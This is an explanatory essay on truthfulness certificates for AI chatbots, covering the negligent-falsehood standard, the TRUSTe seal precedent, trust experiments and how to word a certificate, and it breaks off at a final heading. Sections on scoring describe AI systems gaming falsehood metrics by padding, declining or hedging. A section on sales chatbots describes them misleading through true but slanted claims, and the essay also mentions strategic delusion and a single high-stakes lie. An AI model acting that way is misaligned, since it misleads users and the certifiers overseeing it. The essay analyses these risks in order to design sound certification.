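# How Truthfulness Certificates for AI Systems Can Mislead, and How to Guard Against It

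## What a truthfulness certificate would claim, and three ways it can mislead

A truthfulness certificate is a proposed quality mark for artificial intelligence. An outside body, the certifier, would test an AI system such as a chatbot and state that it meets a set standard for avoiding false statements. Other industries have long had similar marks. Under the American ENERGY STAR programme, manufacturers can submit products for certification, and those that meet strict efficiency requirements carry a label. According to NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, shoppers recognise and rely on this label.

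Shoppers can't measure a refrigerator's power consumption in the shop, so they rely on the label. People who question a chatbot are in much the same position, since they usually ask because they don't know the answer. *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (The Straits Times, May 2026) reports that Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and that nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, so the figure depends on that model's accuracy. The company also found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried errors, so careful readers lose the first cue they would use to judge an answer.

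*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) adds an economic argument for certificates, borrowed from the economist George Akerlof's account of the "market for lemons". When buyers can't tell a careful product from a careless one with the same marketing, they discount every claim equally, and the firm that paid for care gets nothing back for it. An outside certificate would let that firm prove the difference, but only while the certificate reliably reflects quality. If a poor system can earn it too, or if people read more into it than the certifier checked, buyers may end up worse off than with no certificate, because they stop checking for themselves.

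### Truthfulness, honesty and negligent falsehoods

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) describes the idea of certifying AI systems as truthful in some detail, and distinguishes truthfulness from honesty. A system is truthful if everything it states is true, and honest if it believes everything it states. A sincere person with bad information is honest but untruthful, and a machine can be too.

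For a certifier, truthfulness and honesty differ mostly in what can be checked. To test for honesty, a certifier needs some way to find out what a system believes, and it is unclear whether many AI systems have beliefs in any useful sense. A developer who wanted room to deceive could build a system so hard to interpret that nobody could show it to be dishonest. Also, if training rewards a system both for being honest and for making some false statement, the system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood, which Evans and colleagues call "strategic delusion". A truthfulness test doesn't require knowing what the system believes, because the tester compares its statements with the world. Evans and colleagues would keep honesty as a possible extra check.

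A flat ban on false statements would be unworkable. Nobody has a complete list of truths to compare against, and it seems unfair to penalise a system for an error that no system of its day could have caught. The proposed standard is therefore to avoid negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. In the proposal's example, a system selling hats claims that they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only UVB. The claim is negligent if nearly all other sales systems, asked about the same hats, would give a much more accurate answer or admit that they do not know. The standard is based on what AI systems in general can do, because judging each system by its own ability would reward companies for deploying weak ones.

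They acknowledge that this comparison can fail when every seller's system has the same incentive to exaggerate. All the systems may then make the same false claim, so none looks negligent beside the rest. The evaluators would have to build their own comparison system for each line of business, at some expense.

The standard is also narrower than the everyday meaning of "truthful". It covers only false statements, so a system can meet it while selecting true facts in order to mislead, or by never answering anything. A heavily hedged claim can also pass when a confident version would fail. Evans and colleagues would let a system suggest that the Earth is flat, provided it added that almost every scientist disagrees. They allow this so that a truth standard does not entrench current opinion, which is a reasonable worry. But a buyer who sees "truthful" on a product will probably expect something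 stronger.

### Testing a system beforehand, judging its statements afterwards

In this scheme, certification is like a driving test. Before release, a certifier assesses how often the whole system produces negligent falsehoods across many situations, and how bad the worst of them are. Adjudication is like a traffic court. After release, when somebody reports a particular statement, a body rules on whether it broke the standard.

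A certifier needs thorough access to the system before anyone uses it, and some guarantee that the system released to the public is the one it tested. An adjudicator needs records of what the system told people, with the surrounding conversation, and the capacity to judge a great many disputed statements. The certifier has to guess what users will ask, while the adjudicator works from real conversations. But by the time a false answer reaches the adjudicator, someone may already have acted on it, and falsehoods that nobody notices are never reported. Evans and colleagues see advantages in combining the two approaches, and suggest linking them by searching a system's first few hundred conversations after release for falsehoods, where the users consent.

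They leave open whether certificates should be voluntary, displayed by firms whose customers want them, or compulsory in some places, such as an app store. They also call for small experiments before anyone builds a full system, because they think designs made without testing would probably miss something important.

### One certification, from submission to update

A company that has built a chatbot to answer questions about welfare benefits might apply for a truthfulness certificate to help sell it to local councils.

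First, the company submits the whole system: the language model, the company's instructions to it, the benefit rules the model searches and the filters on its output, all of which shape the answers. By this point the company has had months to prepare and knows roughly what the certifier will measure. Test-gaming, which means raising the score without improving the quality the test is supposed to measure, can therefore begin before the certifier asks any questions.

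A measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to track once people are rewarded for raising it, a general pattern known as Goodhart's law. Suppose a call centre manager notices that the best staff handle the most calls per hour. The count is a fair guide to good work until the manager starts paying a bonus for it. Staff then hurry callers off the line with their problems unsolved, the callers ring back, and each repeat call raises the count further.

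Evans and colleagues describe a version of this for truthfulness. Suppose the certifier divides the number of false claims by the total number of claims. A chatbot whose typical answer contains ten claims, one of them false, has a falsehood rate of 10 per cent. If the developer trains it to add ten obvious truths to each answer ("rent is a housing cost"), the rate drops to 5 per cent, but the claimant still gets the same false statement, in an answer twice as long. A developer can also produce this result without intending to cheat, by trying many changes and keeping those that raise the score. Evans and colleagues suggest combining several measures.

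The certifier then tests the system. It has to decide what to count, because the share of claims that are false, the share of answers that contain a falsehood and the share of conversations that contain one can be very different for the same chatbot. It also needs to ask many questions. If a system gives a false answer to one question in every thousand, a test of a thousand independent questions has about a 37 per cent chance of finding no false answers. A councillor might take that result to mean that the chatbot makes no mistakes, yet it would give about a thousand false answers in a million.

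The choice of questions matters as much as the number. In early 2026 the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, ran more than 22,000 prompts through language models, modelled on what people ask about public services. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reported that many answers were correct, but quality varied a good deal, particularly on specialised or less common queries, and the models rarely responded that they didn't know. So the same chatbot could get a good or a mediocre result, depending on how many unusual questions the certifier included.

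Suppose the benefits chatbot passes. The certifier asked it 5,000 questions and found a falsehood in 25 of the answers, under the limit of 50 it had set. The certifier can truthfully state that this version, tested in March on questions about benefits, gave a false answer to one question in 200. A badge on the council's website reading "certified truthful" would leave out the version, the date, the subject and the error rate.

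A certificate can give users false assurance, meaning confidence that goes beyond what the testing supports, even when the certifier has done everything properly. A claimant who sees the badge may stop checking the chatbot's answers against the official letter, or ask it about her immigration status, which the certifier never tested. People already trust automated systems too much without a badge. The International AI Safety Report, as quoted by Computer Weekly, found that users follow wrong advice from these systems because they miss the signs of error or take the machine's judgement to be better than their own. A certificate gives them another reason to do so.

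Six months later the company swaps in a cheaper model, rewrites the instructions and adds a section on housing, but keeps the badge. The certificate now describes a product that nobody is using, and the claimant cannot tell, because the software runs on the company's machines. Computer scientists call proving to a distant user which software is running "remote attestation", and Evans and colleagues knew of no general solution that did not involve trusting some part of the remote hardware or software. Their fallback is occasional audits, with heavy penalties for any developer caught deploying something other than the certified system. A user could at least confirm which company runs the chatbot and that no certifier has ever withdrawn a certificate from that company, but the company's record would not show a change that no audit has caught.

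A certificate can go out of date even if the developer changes nothing. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish report on a British test of chatbots, says that DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September 2026, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. The same answer would have been correct in June. Gemini and Claude sometimes presented a weekly asylum support rate of £8.86 as current, more than a year after £9.95 had replaced it. For a chatbot that answers questions about entitlements, outdated information may well do more harm than a change of model.

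### What exists in October 2026

No organisation appears to offer a certificate of truthfulness for an AI system. The closest in name is *Content Certification*, a commercial service from TruthVouch, which advertises certificates for individual pieces of AI-written text, each with a score from 0 to 100. The head of TÜV AI Lab, part of Germany's network of technical inspection bodies, has called for compulsory checks on chatbots before release, but dts Nachrichtenagentur's *TÜV will Pflichtprüfung für KI-Sprachmodelle* (2026) makes clear that her concern is safety. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared existing instruments for governing AI with certification in healthcare, sustainability and security. They found none that combined a baseline for good governance, independently verified evidence of benefit, and a signal that buyers could use. They are arguing for certification, and their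 standard is high because it requires proof that a system does good as well as proof that it avoids harm.

The British Standards Institution (BSI), the United Kingdom's national standards body, which also sells testing and certification, offers the closest working service to a truthfulness certificate. On 14 October 2026 it announced three assessments for AI products, one of them for applications built on large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots. According to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, the testing can cover the correctness of answers, factual consistency, relevance to the context, toxicity and the quality of summaries. Factual consistency usually means agreement with the documents a system draws on, so a chatbot can be factually consistent while repeating false information from an out-of-date leaflet.

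BSI tests the finished application with the customer's own data, prompts, retrieval system and guardrails in place. This is a strength, because it partly addresses a complaint by Papakonstantinou and colleagues that most assurance work examines a model in isolation and so leaves out much of what determines how it behaves in use. The customer receives an independent evaluation of the results, with strengths and areas for improvement, which it can use in deployment decisions or show to buyers. BSI's page advertising the service, *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models*, mentions neither a pass mark nor a certificate.

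It does carry the line "Prove that the LLM you have adapted can be trusted", but a set of measurements cannot prove that much. BSI's own products could also be confused with one another. Its Mark of Trust and the accompanying certificate belong to a separate scheme that assesses how well a firm identifies and manages the risks of an AI product. Someone who saw that mark beside a chatbot could easily take it as a promise about the answers. There is demand for such reassurance. In a survey BSI cites, 67 per cent of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them.

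Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, announced a standing test of leading AI models, with public results, in *A benchmark for AI to build trust*. The first results came out in mid-October. For ten weeks from mid-July, its staff put the same 22 questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok every day. They marked the answers by hand for factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and what the charity calls civic responsibility, which includes balance on democratic questions. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes the results as mixed. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central piece of misinformation on the more sensitive topics. But some models presented old information as current, and several gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all of it.

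When the testers asked every day when England had last won a major football trophy, several models correctly answered 2025, the year of the women's team's European title, on some days and 2022 on others. A certifier who tested one of these models only once would have missed this variation, and the result would have depended on the day of the test.

The benchmark has limits as a model for certification, most of which follow from its purpose. Twenty-two questions are far too few to establish a low falsehood rate, even on British public affairs. Full Fact publishes its questions and benchmark answers, which lets outsiders check the marking but would also let a developer train on them. It plans further reports over the coming year and does not describe a certificate.

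One error in the results shows roughly how the negligence standard would work in practice. On 4 August, asked how many migrants had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026, Gemini answered 12,210. According to TRT Haber, the fact-checkers found that it had subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from the total of 14,526 up to 1 August. Its answer therefore included people who landed on 1 August. Most of the other models gave the right figure, so on the comparison that Evans and colleagues propose, this would probably count as a negligent falsehood, even though the number was close and nothing suggests an intent to deceive.

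## Wording the certificate so that users do not trust it too far

### What users lose when they check less

A false answer does most of its damage when somebody acts on it, and people who check first will often catch the mistake. Suppose, to keep things simple, that a check always catches an error, and that users are as likely to check a true answer as a false one. Then

errors acted on = falsehood rate × share of answers not checked.

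A certificate can lead to users being misled more often even when the AI system has become more truthful, because they check fewer of its answers. Suppose a chatbot answers 10 per cent of questions falsely and users check 80 per cent of its answers. They rely on the other 20 per cent unchecked, so 2 per cent of all answers mislead someone. If the developer then cuts the falsehood rate to 3 per cent to earn a certificate, and users who see the badge check only 10 per cent of answers, they rely on 90 per cent unchecked, and 2.7 per cent of all answers mislead someone.

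Let f be the falsehood rate and u the share of answers that users don't check, with 0 marking the period before certification and 1 the period after. Users act on fewer errors after certification only if f₁ × u₁ < f₀ × u₀, or u₁/u₀ < f₀/f₁, so the unchecked share must grow by a smaller factor than the falsehood rate falls. In the example, the falsehood rate fell by a factor of 3.3, but the unchecked share grew by a factor of 4.5. Users would have broken even if they had kept checking a third of the answers. If the falsehood rate had fallen below 2 per cent (f₀ × u₀), they would have been better off even without checking any answers.

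The example assumes that the chatbot improved. If its falsehood rate was 3 per cent all along and the badge only reports it, users check less while accuracy stays the same, and errors acted on rise from 0.6 to 2.7 per cent. A certificate reduces errors by pushing a developer to improve its product or by moving users away from a worse one.

Real checks miss some errors. If a check catches only half of them, certification cuts the share of answers that are wrong and acted on from 6.0 to 2.85 per cent, even though users check less. The fall in checking therefore matters most where checking works, as when a claimant compares an answer with an official letter, and much less where users would only have asked another chatbot. People also choose what to check, which ought to help, but they tend to accept polished answers unchecked, and those were the most likely to contain hidden errors in Forum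 AI's test.

Users who stop checking also save time. Let k be the time a check takes and H the average loss from acting on an error, measured in time. The user's average loss per answer is 0.8k + 0.02H before certification and 0.1k + 0.027H afterwards. Certification therefore saves 0.7k and adds 0.007H, so users gain when H is less than 100 times k. If a check takes five minutes, they gain as long as the average mistake sets them back less than about eight hours. A wrong opening time probably falls below that limit, but a missed deadline for a benefits appeal does not.

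Some of the drop in checking is therefore sensible. Suppose a mistake would be as bad for someone as having to do 20 checks. At a falsehood rate of 10 per cent, the expected loss from not checking an answer equals two checks, so that person should check every answer. At 3 per cent, it equals 0.6 of a check, so checking is no longer worthwhile. The drop becomes a problem when people also stop checking answers whose stakes still justify it.

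### Fewer harms, but larger ones

Averages can hide a change in which mistakes people make. Evans and colleagues list one such change among the drawbacks of their own proposal. People who distrust AI systems risk little on unverified claims from them, which limits the damage when a claim is false. People who trust the systems will rely on them for bigger decisions. Truthfulness standards would raise trust but still let through occasional falsehoods, so they might increase the number of large-scale harms.

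One of their two replies is that total harm would plausibly still fall, since many small harms can add up to more than a few large ones. This depends on how far people widen their use of the system. Suppose a council chatbot's false answers about forms and opening hours used to cost claimants £200 a month, and certification removed that loss entirely. If 100 claimants a month now also rely on the chatbot to decide whether to appeal, and it misleads 3 per cent of them at a cost of £1,000 each, the monthly loss is £3,000. If only two or three claimants a year relied on it for that decision, the reply would hold.

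Their other reply is that people could still take further precautions in high-stakes uses, by demanding extra safeguards from the system or corroborating its statements before relying on them. That is good advice, but it is in tension with their case for truthfulness standards. They expect standards to take fewer resources in the long run than the alternatives, because people could act on most AI statements without stopping to reflect on them, whereas verifying every important statement takes more work as the number of statements grows. The two positions are compatible only if users know which questions need extra care, and a certificate that reads "truthful" doesn't help them identify those questions.

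### When the system has something to gain by misleading

A critic of the 2021 proposal has made the stronger argument that a certificate could leave users worse off even if certified systems almost never said anything false. The argument concerns systems whose training rewards something other than informing people, such as closing a sale.

Misleading customers sometimes helps to close a sale, so training will tend to favour it even if nobody at the company wants that. A truthfulness standard covers only false statements, so the system can still mislead with stories, emotional appeals, hints, claims that fall just short of negligence, and true facts that customers predictably misread. If training still rewards sales, it will push the system towards whichever of these work. Removing 95 per cent of the available tricks may achieve little if the system then uses the other 5 per cent far more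 often. The critic calls this "displaced harm" and compares it to forbidding a champion chess program to give checkmate with its queen, when an ordinary player would still lose just as often.

Meanwhile, customers who see the certificate become more trusting. Few know that the standard covers only explicit claims, so they also become less wary of the stories and hints. The critic calls this "indirect harm" and worries about it mainly in combination with displacement, because customers then lower their guard against the methods the system has begun to use more. The table illustrates this with invented figures for a sales chatbot.

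| Situation | Conversations with a falsehood | Conversations that mislead by other means | Share of falsehoods / other means that users see through | Conversations in which users are misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate | 8% | 2% | 75% / 50% | 3.0% |
| Certificate, nothing else changes | 1% | 2% | 75% / 50% | 1.25% |
| Misleading shifts to other means | 1% | 7% | 75% / 50% | 3.75% |
| Users become more trusting | 1% | 2% | 25% / 20% | 2.35% |
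| Both | 1% | 7% | 25% / 20% | 6.35% |

With these numbers, extra trust alone still leaves users better off than without a certificate. Displacement alone leaves them slightly worse off, because they find slanted truths harder to spot than lies. Together, the two effects more than double the original harm.

The argument applies only if the system has an incentive to mislead and is skilled enough to do so without lying. The council's benefits chatbot has no obvious incentive, so its mistakes would mostly be accidents and only the rise in trust would matter. A chatbot that sells insurance, or one whose developer profits from long conversations, fits the argument much better, though a clumsy chatbot may just lose sales when it has to stop lying.

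The critic also concedes that if subtle manipulation works better than lying anyway, capable systems will adopt it with or without the standard, which would make the standard useless rather than harmful. The standard can do harm only if it takes away some advantage of lying, such as speed. Customers would then meet fewer crude lies than they would without the standard, and so would not learn to be wary. The critic raises this as a possibility to rule out and does not claim that it is likely.

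Follow-up questions could help with misleading omissions, which a standard against explicit falsehoods can miss. If a customer asks "Did you leave out anything that would have changed my mind?", a false reply is an explicit falsehood, which the standard covers. Specialists could systematically ask a system such questions during certification. The method is weaker after release, because most customers won't think to ask, and a system that knows a customer well may be able to predict when a false reply would go undetected.

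Even someone who doubts the whole chain might accept the critic's reason for worrying more about too much trust than too little. Firms and users who distrust a useful system lose time and money, which pushes them to reconsider, but misplaced trust can last for years because the people it harms may never find out. The critic would therefore work hard to publicise a standard's limits, above all by letting people be misled, in a harmless setting, by a system that met the standard, and realise it afterwards.

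### What seals do to trust, and to behaviour

These arguments assume that a certificate makes people more trusting, but experiments only partly support this. In *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, Scharowski et al. (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 more, a sample representative of the Swiss census. Labels significantly raised people's trust in AI systems and their willingness to use them, particularly when the stakes were high. In *In seal we trust?*, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found that seals generally made no difference to trust, though trust in the system rose among participants who trusted the issuing institution. Participants most wanted seals showing that somebody had verified the system, but they also understood this kind of seal least.

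Trust in a certificate also seems to depend on who issues it. Kahdan, Stead and Salge (2024), in *How to Certify AI*, report that the choice of certifying organisation affected perceived trustworthiness more than any other feature of a certificate, including its criteria and how often the certifier repeats its checks. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, interviewed 16 practitioners about labels for AI models and found that usability and the credibility of the labelling authority influenced trust most. So a certificate from an unknown body may have very little effect, good or bad, and the risk of false assurance is greatest when people already respect the certifier.

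One explanation for the conflicting results is a "trust tipping point", an idea from research on website seals. In this view, a seal helps a product people have some doubts about but adds nothing once they trust it. Nobody has settled whether this explains the difference between the Swiss results and those of Wischnewski and colleagues.

The word on the label seems to matter less than one might expect. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024), 478 people read a text about either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", then answered questions about three situations in which AI helps a driver to plan, park or steer. The two groups didn't differ in how much they blamed the AI, how accountable they held it, or how confident they would feel using it. The "trustworthy" group scored higher on two of eight further questions: they were more inclined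 to think that the technology would be easy to learn (p = 0.048) and that it "cares about our well-being" (p = 0.003). With eight questions, the first result could easily be luck. The second is firmer, though it may partly reflect the definition this group had read, which mentioned caring about ethical norms. There was no group without a label, so the experiment can't show how either word compares with no label.

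These are all measures of what people say. In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) also asked 520 people in Germany how much of an imagined €100,000 inheritance they would hand to an adviser. Some participants had an automated "robo-advisor" with no information about its quality. Others had the same robo-advisor with either a TÜV certificate or a mathematical proof that it worked as intended. A comparison group had a certified human adviser.

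Average trust in the three robo-advisors was 3.16, 3.06 and 3.04 on a five-point scale, which is no meaningful difference. People handed over average sums of about €51,700, €54,500 and €56,000, and those differences were also well within what chance could produce. But people felt they understood the system better with each level of assurance, though only the difference between no information and the proof was clearly reliable. This is slightly worrying, since a proof or a certificate gives little information about how an adviser works.

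Tausch and colleagues then told participants that the investment had either gained 10 per cent a year or lost 3 per cent. Trust differed between these groups by 1.25 standard deviations, a very large effect, although participants had also read that market conditions were partly responsible. The money was imaginary, which may have muted the effect of the certificate, but people still reacted to the results. Chatbot users will probably judge a chatbot by its results too. If 3 per cent of its answers are false, about 74 per cent of people who ask it ten questions will get only true answers. If 10 per cent are false, about 35 per cent still will. A few days of use may therefore give people more misplaced confidence than any badge.

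If labels can raise trust, warnings might lower it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,610 people. Each person talked to a chatbot about a real quarrel from their own life. The chatbot's instructions made it sycophantic, so it treated whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. Some people saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first stated only that the chatbot was AI, the second added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the third also warned that this can harm relationships and well-being.

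The plain banner had no detectable effect. The two stronger ones slightly lowered trust in the chatbot's morals, by 0.16 to 0.18 of a standard deviation, and made people less likely to say they would come back to it. But people remained about as convinced that they had been in the right, and about as unwilling to make amends. Their conviction fell by 0.08 to 0.09 of a standard deviation, too little to distinguish from chance. The margins of error reach 0.20, above the 0.15 that the researchers had set beforehand as the smallest effect worth caring about, so a modest benefit is still possible, but the results rule out a large one.

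It is unclear how far this carries over to factual errors, because flattery affects how people see themselves and a wrong benefit rate doesn't. Ibrahim and colleagues note that fact-checkers' warnings, which are attached to particular claims, do reduce belief in false content. A general caution on a certificate looks more like the banner.

People can evidently rely on a system's answers more or less than their stated opinions of it suggest. To use the break-even formula, a certifier would need to know how many more answers people leave unchecked once they have seen a badge. These experiments measured trust, willingness to use, imaginary investments and attitudes to a quarrel, none of which can substitute for that number. Before a scheme began, a certifier could cheaply run a trial that logged how often users opened the source behind an answer, with and without a badge.

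### The TRUSTe seal

Website privacy seals are a precedent. TRUSTe, founded in 1996, sold seals to websites that met its standards for handling personal information. According to Datamation's *How Trustworthy Is the TRUSTe Logo*, a seal cost up to $7,000 a year, and researchers had long complained that a site could earn one by having a privacy policy, whether or not the policy was good.

Benjamin Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* compared sites with and without the TRUSTe seal, using a list of more than 500,000 leading websites from a major internet provider. It judged them by the ratings of an outside service, SiteAdvisor, which sent automated programs to check websites for bad behaviour. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4 per cent of the certified sites untrustworthy, against 2.5 per cent of the rest. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and a different measure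 might have given different figures. Sites that sell things also have more opportunities to misbehave than sites that don't, and more reason to buy a seal. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* allowed for this by looking only at "complex" commercial sites, and the gap remained.

Nearly 95 per cent of the sealed sites passed SiteAdvisor's checks, which helps to explain why the seal was valuable to those that failed. Edelman (2006) points out that users who have seen a seal on dozens of legitimate sites will trust a dubious site that displays it. The dubious site also has more to gain. Suppose a seal costs $7,000. A well-known shop whose customers already trust it might gain only $3,000 in extra sales, so it won't buy one. An unknown shop with bad habits might gain $30,000, so it will. If the issuer's checks don't turn the bad shop away, the seal will attract the sellers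 whom buyers should most avoid. Economists call this adverse selection, and Edelman blames it on lax verification. He adds that issuers collected a fee for each certificate and nothing for a rejection, so they had little reason to be strict.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, replying that on average 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. Both sides' figures could be right. An issuer can turn away one applicant in eight and still attract an unusually bad set of applicants, and a site can improve its privacy policy and still offer harmful downloads. TRUSTe's stated standards concerned privacy and informed choice about personal data, which a shopper who saw the word "trust" in the seal's name could hardly be expected to know.

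In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against TRUSTe for not doing annual rechecks it had claimed to do. A site could therefore keep displaying a seal that implied a recent inspection when there had been none.

A truthfulness certificate could appeal most to the makers of obscure, unreliable chatbots, because a large developer whose chatbot people already trust has little to gain from one. Strict testing is the main protection, because an unreliable chatbot will fail a good test and a reliable one will pass at little extra cost. Stating the falsehood rate on the certificate also helps, because the public can then see when a system that passed is still weak.

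### A rate, a scope and the known failures

A pass mark is easy to read, and the practitioners whom Fischer and colleagues interviewed liked labels for their simplicity. One compared using them to looking for a washing machine in a shop. But a pass mark doesn't show how many false answers a system gave. In the benefits example, the certifier allowed up to 50 false answers in 5,000, so a chatbot with 25 and one with 49 would carry the same badge, even though users of the second would meet nearly twice as many falsehoods.

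People can use a rate to estimate how many false answers to expect. If a certificate says "About 1 answer in 200 was false", a claimant who asks 20 questions has roughly a 10 per cent chance of getting at least one false answer, and a council whose chatbot gives 10,000 answers a month should expect about 50 false ones. But a rate can look more exact than it is. Finding 25 falsehoods in 5,000 answers is consistent with a true rate of about 3 to 7 in 1,000, and the rate and any estimates based on it apply only to the mix of questions that the certifier asked. A certificate could put the rounded figure on the badge and the range behind a link. If the certifier also wants a pass mark, the badge can show it beside the rate.

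The certificate's name needs as much care as the number it reports. The critic of the 2021 proposal would keep "truthful" for a system that makes only true statements, and use "credible" for one that rarely states egregious untruths, which is about as much as a test can establish. Experiments would have to show whether this change reduces misplaced trust, and Dorsch and Deroy's results suggest that a single word won't do much. They also found no disadvantage in using the more modest word, so it is still a reasonable choice for a certifier.

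"Certified" is a risky word as well. In computer security, researchers use "certified robustness" for a guarantee that small changes to an input, such as a photograph, won't change an AI system's output. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the guarantee holds even when the output is wrong. They worry that people who hear "certified" will think the system is secure and leave out other protections.

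The certificate should state the version tested, the date of the test, the subjects covered, the subjects left out and when the certificate expires. It should also say that the test looked for false statements and may have missed answers that mislead without containing one. People tend not to read these details on a badge, so some of them are better placed on the chatbot's own screen. If a claimant asks the benefits chatbot about her immigration status, a line above the answer could say that nobody has tested the chatbot on immigration. The certificate should also name what the certifier examined. Kahdan and colleagues found that, for high-risk uses, people trust a certificate for the application itself more than one for the developer's management or working methods, so blurring the two leads people to trust the application more than the testing justifies.

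Developers will probably resist printing the known failures more than any other part of the certificate. A certifier has a list of every question that the system got wrong, and it can publish a few typical ones, with the false answer beside the true one. This is close to the critic's recommendation to show people the worst things that can still pass the standard. Examples may work better than cautions. In the robo-advisor experiment, news of a bad result changed trust a great deal, and a certificate hardly changed it. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that generic warnings fail partly because people don't feel that the warnings apply to them. A claimant may feel that a warning applies to her if it says that the chatbot quoted last year's rate for the benefit she receives. But users may also overreact to examples, as participants in the robo-advisor experiment did when they marked their adviser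 down for losses that the market had partly caused. The examples should therefore appear next to the certified rate.

For the benefits chatbot, the text might read: "In March 2026 we asked this version 5,000 questions about benefits. About 1 answer in 200 was false. Most of the false answers gave old payment rates. We did not test housing or immigration. Before you act on an amount or a deadline, check it against your letter." The last sentence may help users most, because mistakes about amounts and deadlines do the most harm and users can check these details quickly and reliably. Users who do so can safely stop checking much of the rest.

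A company paying for a certificate would rather display a plain badge, and a certifier that depends on its fees will feel pressure to agree. The certifier could make displaying the full text a condition of using its name, so that a company that leaves out the error rate and the examples loses the right to show the badge.

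## Choosing a score that cannot be raised without more truth

Once a certificate includes a falsehood rate, developers will compete to lower it. They can do this by making a system more accurate, or by changing how it answers so that it scores better with the same knowledge. Which is easier depends largely on what the certifier counts.

### Padding, declining and hedging

Padding answers with obvious truths can greatly reduce the share of claims that are false. If a chatbot's answers to 20 questions contain 100 claims, 10 of them false, adding 400 true claims cuts that share from 10 to 2 per cent.

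Evans and colleagues list other units a certifier could use, including words, questions and conversations. Counting falsehoods per word has the same weakness as counting them per claim, because the developer controls how much the chatbot writes. A developer can also shorten conversations, which leaves less room for falsehoods in each. Of these units, the certifier controls only the number of questions in the test. Measured per question, the padded chatbot still makes 10 false statements in 20 questions. Counting every falsehood is better than counting the answers that contain one, because with the second method a developer gains nothing by removing five of an answer's six errors.

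Falsehoods per question can still fall if the model answers fewer questions. Suppose the certifier sorts 1,000 questions into five groups of 200, from easiest to hardest, and a model gets 198, 180, 150, 110 and 60 of them right. If it answers everything, it gives 698 right answers and 302 wrong ones. If the developer trains it to decline everything outside the easiest group, it gives 198 right answers and 2 wrong ones. The falsehood rate drops from 30 per cent to 0.2 per cent without any gain in the model's knowledge, and users get 500 fewer correct answers.

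Abstaining can be legitimate. In the hardest group, the model was wrong 140 times out of 200, and most users would have been better off if it had said nothing. In the second-easiest group, it gave up 180 right answers to avoid 20 wrong ones, which is a bad trade for most purposes. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) points out that declining when uncertain prevents invented content but adds no factual knowledge.

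A developer who wants the chatbot to refuse less often can make it hedge instead. If the certifier counts only confident falsehoods, "the deadline is three months" becomes "the deadline may be three months, though rules vary", and the error is no longer counted. A claimant whose real deadline is one month will probably still miss it.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a test of 1,000 short factual questions from Google, has a sensible rule for grading hedged answers. If the answer settles on one candidate, the grader marks that candidate right or wrong. If it lists several without choosing, the grader treats the question as unanswered, so a model can't raise its score by naming every possibility. But the rule gives no credit for real doubt. A model that puts "probably" before a wrong answer scores the same as one that sounds certain.

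The certifier can score a system's stated confidence separately by checking its calibration. A system is calibrated if the statements it calls 70 per cent likely turn out true about 70 per cent of the time. This check can also be gamed. A chatbot that is right 70 per cent of the time becomes perfectly calibrated by attaching "70 per cent sure" to every answer, but its users can't tell which answers to check. Evans and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a system assigns 90 per cent confidence to nine clearly true statements and one clearly false one. It passes the calibration check but seriously misleads people once, like a person who earns trust by being accurate and then tells a single high-stakes lie.

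The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, helps discourage blanket hedging. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting a true answer as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower is better. The chatbot that is always "70 per cent sure" and gets 700 of 1,000 answers right scores 0.21. Another chatbot with the same number of right answers might be 98 per cent sure of half its answers and 42 per cent sure of the rest. If both figures are accurate, it scores 0.13. It gets no more answers right, but it gives people better information about when to rely on it.

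Averaging causes a different problem. Suppose the certifier gives each claim an accuracy mark from 0 to 1. One chatbot makes 100 claims, of which 20 are slightly off and get 0.9. Another makes 99 perfect claims and tells one flat falsehood, which gets 0. Their averages are 98 and 99 per cent, so the chatbot with the flat falsehood scores higher. Evans and colleagues suggest scoring each claim's falsity as (1 − accuracy) raised to a power *a*. A larger *a* gives more weight to the worst statements. With *a* = 2, the 20 small errors add up to 0.2 and the flat falsehood counts as 1, so the chatbot with the flat falsehood now ranks lower.

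This formula measures how false a claim is, which can be quite different from how much harm it does. A claimant may lose her appeal because a deadline was wrong by one day, while a wildly false story about a pop song may harm nobody. Before testing starts, a certifier would need to mark the questions where an error could do serious harm, so that nobody can argue about the choice once the results are in.

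### The price of a wrong answer

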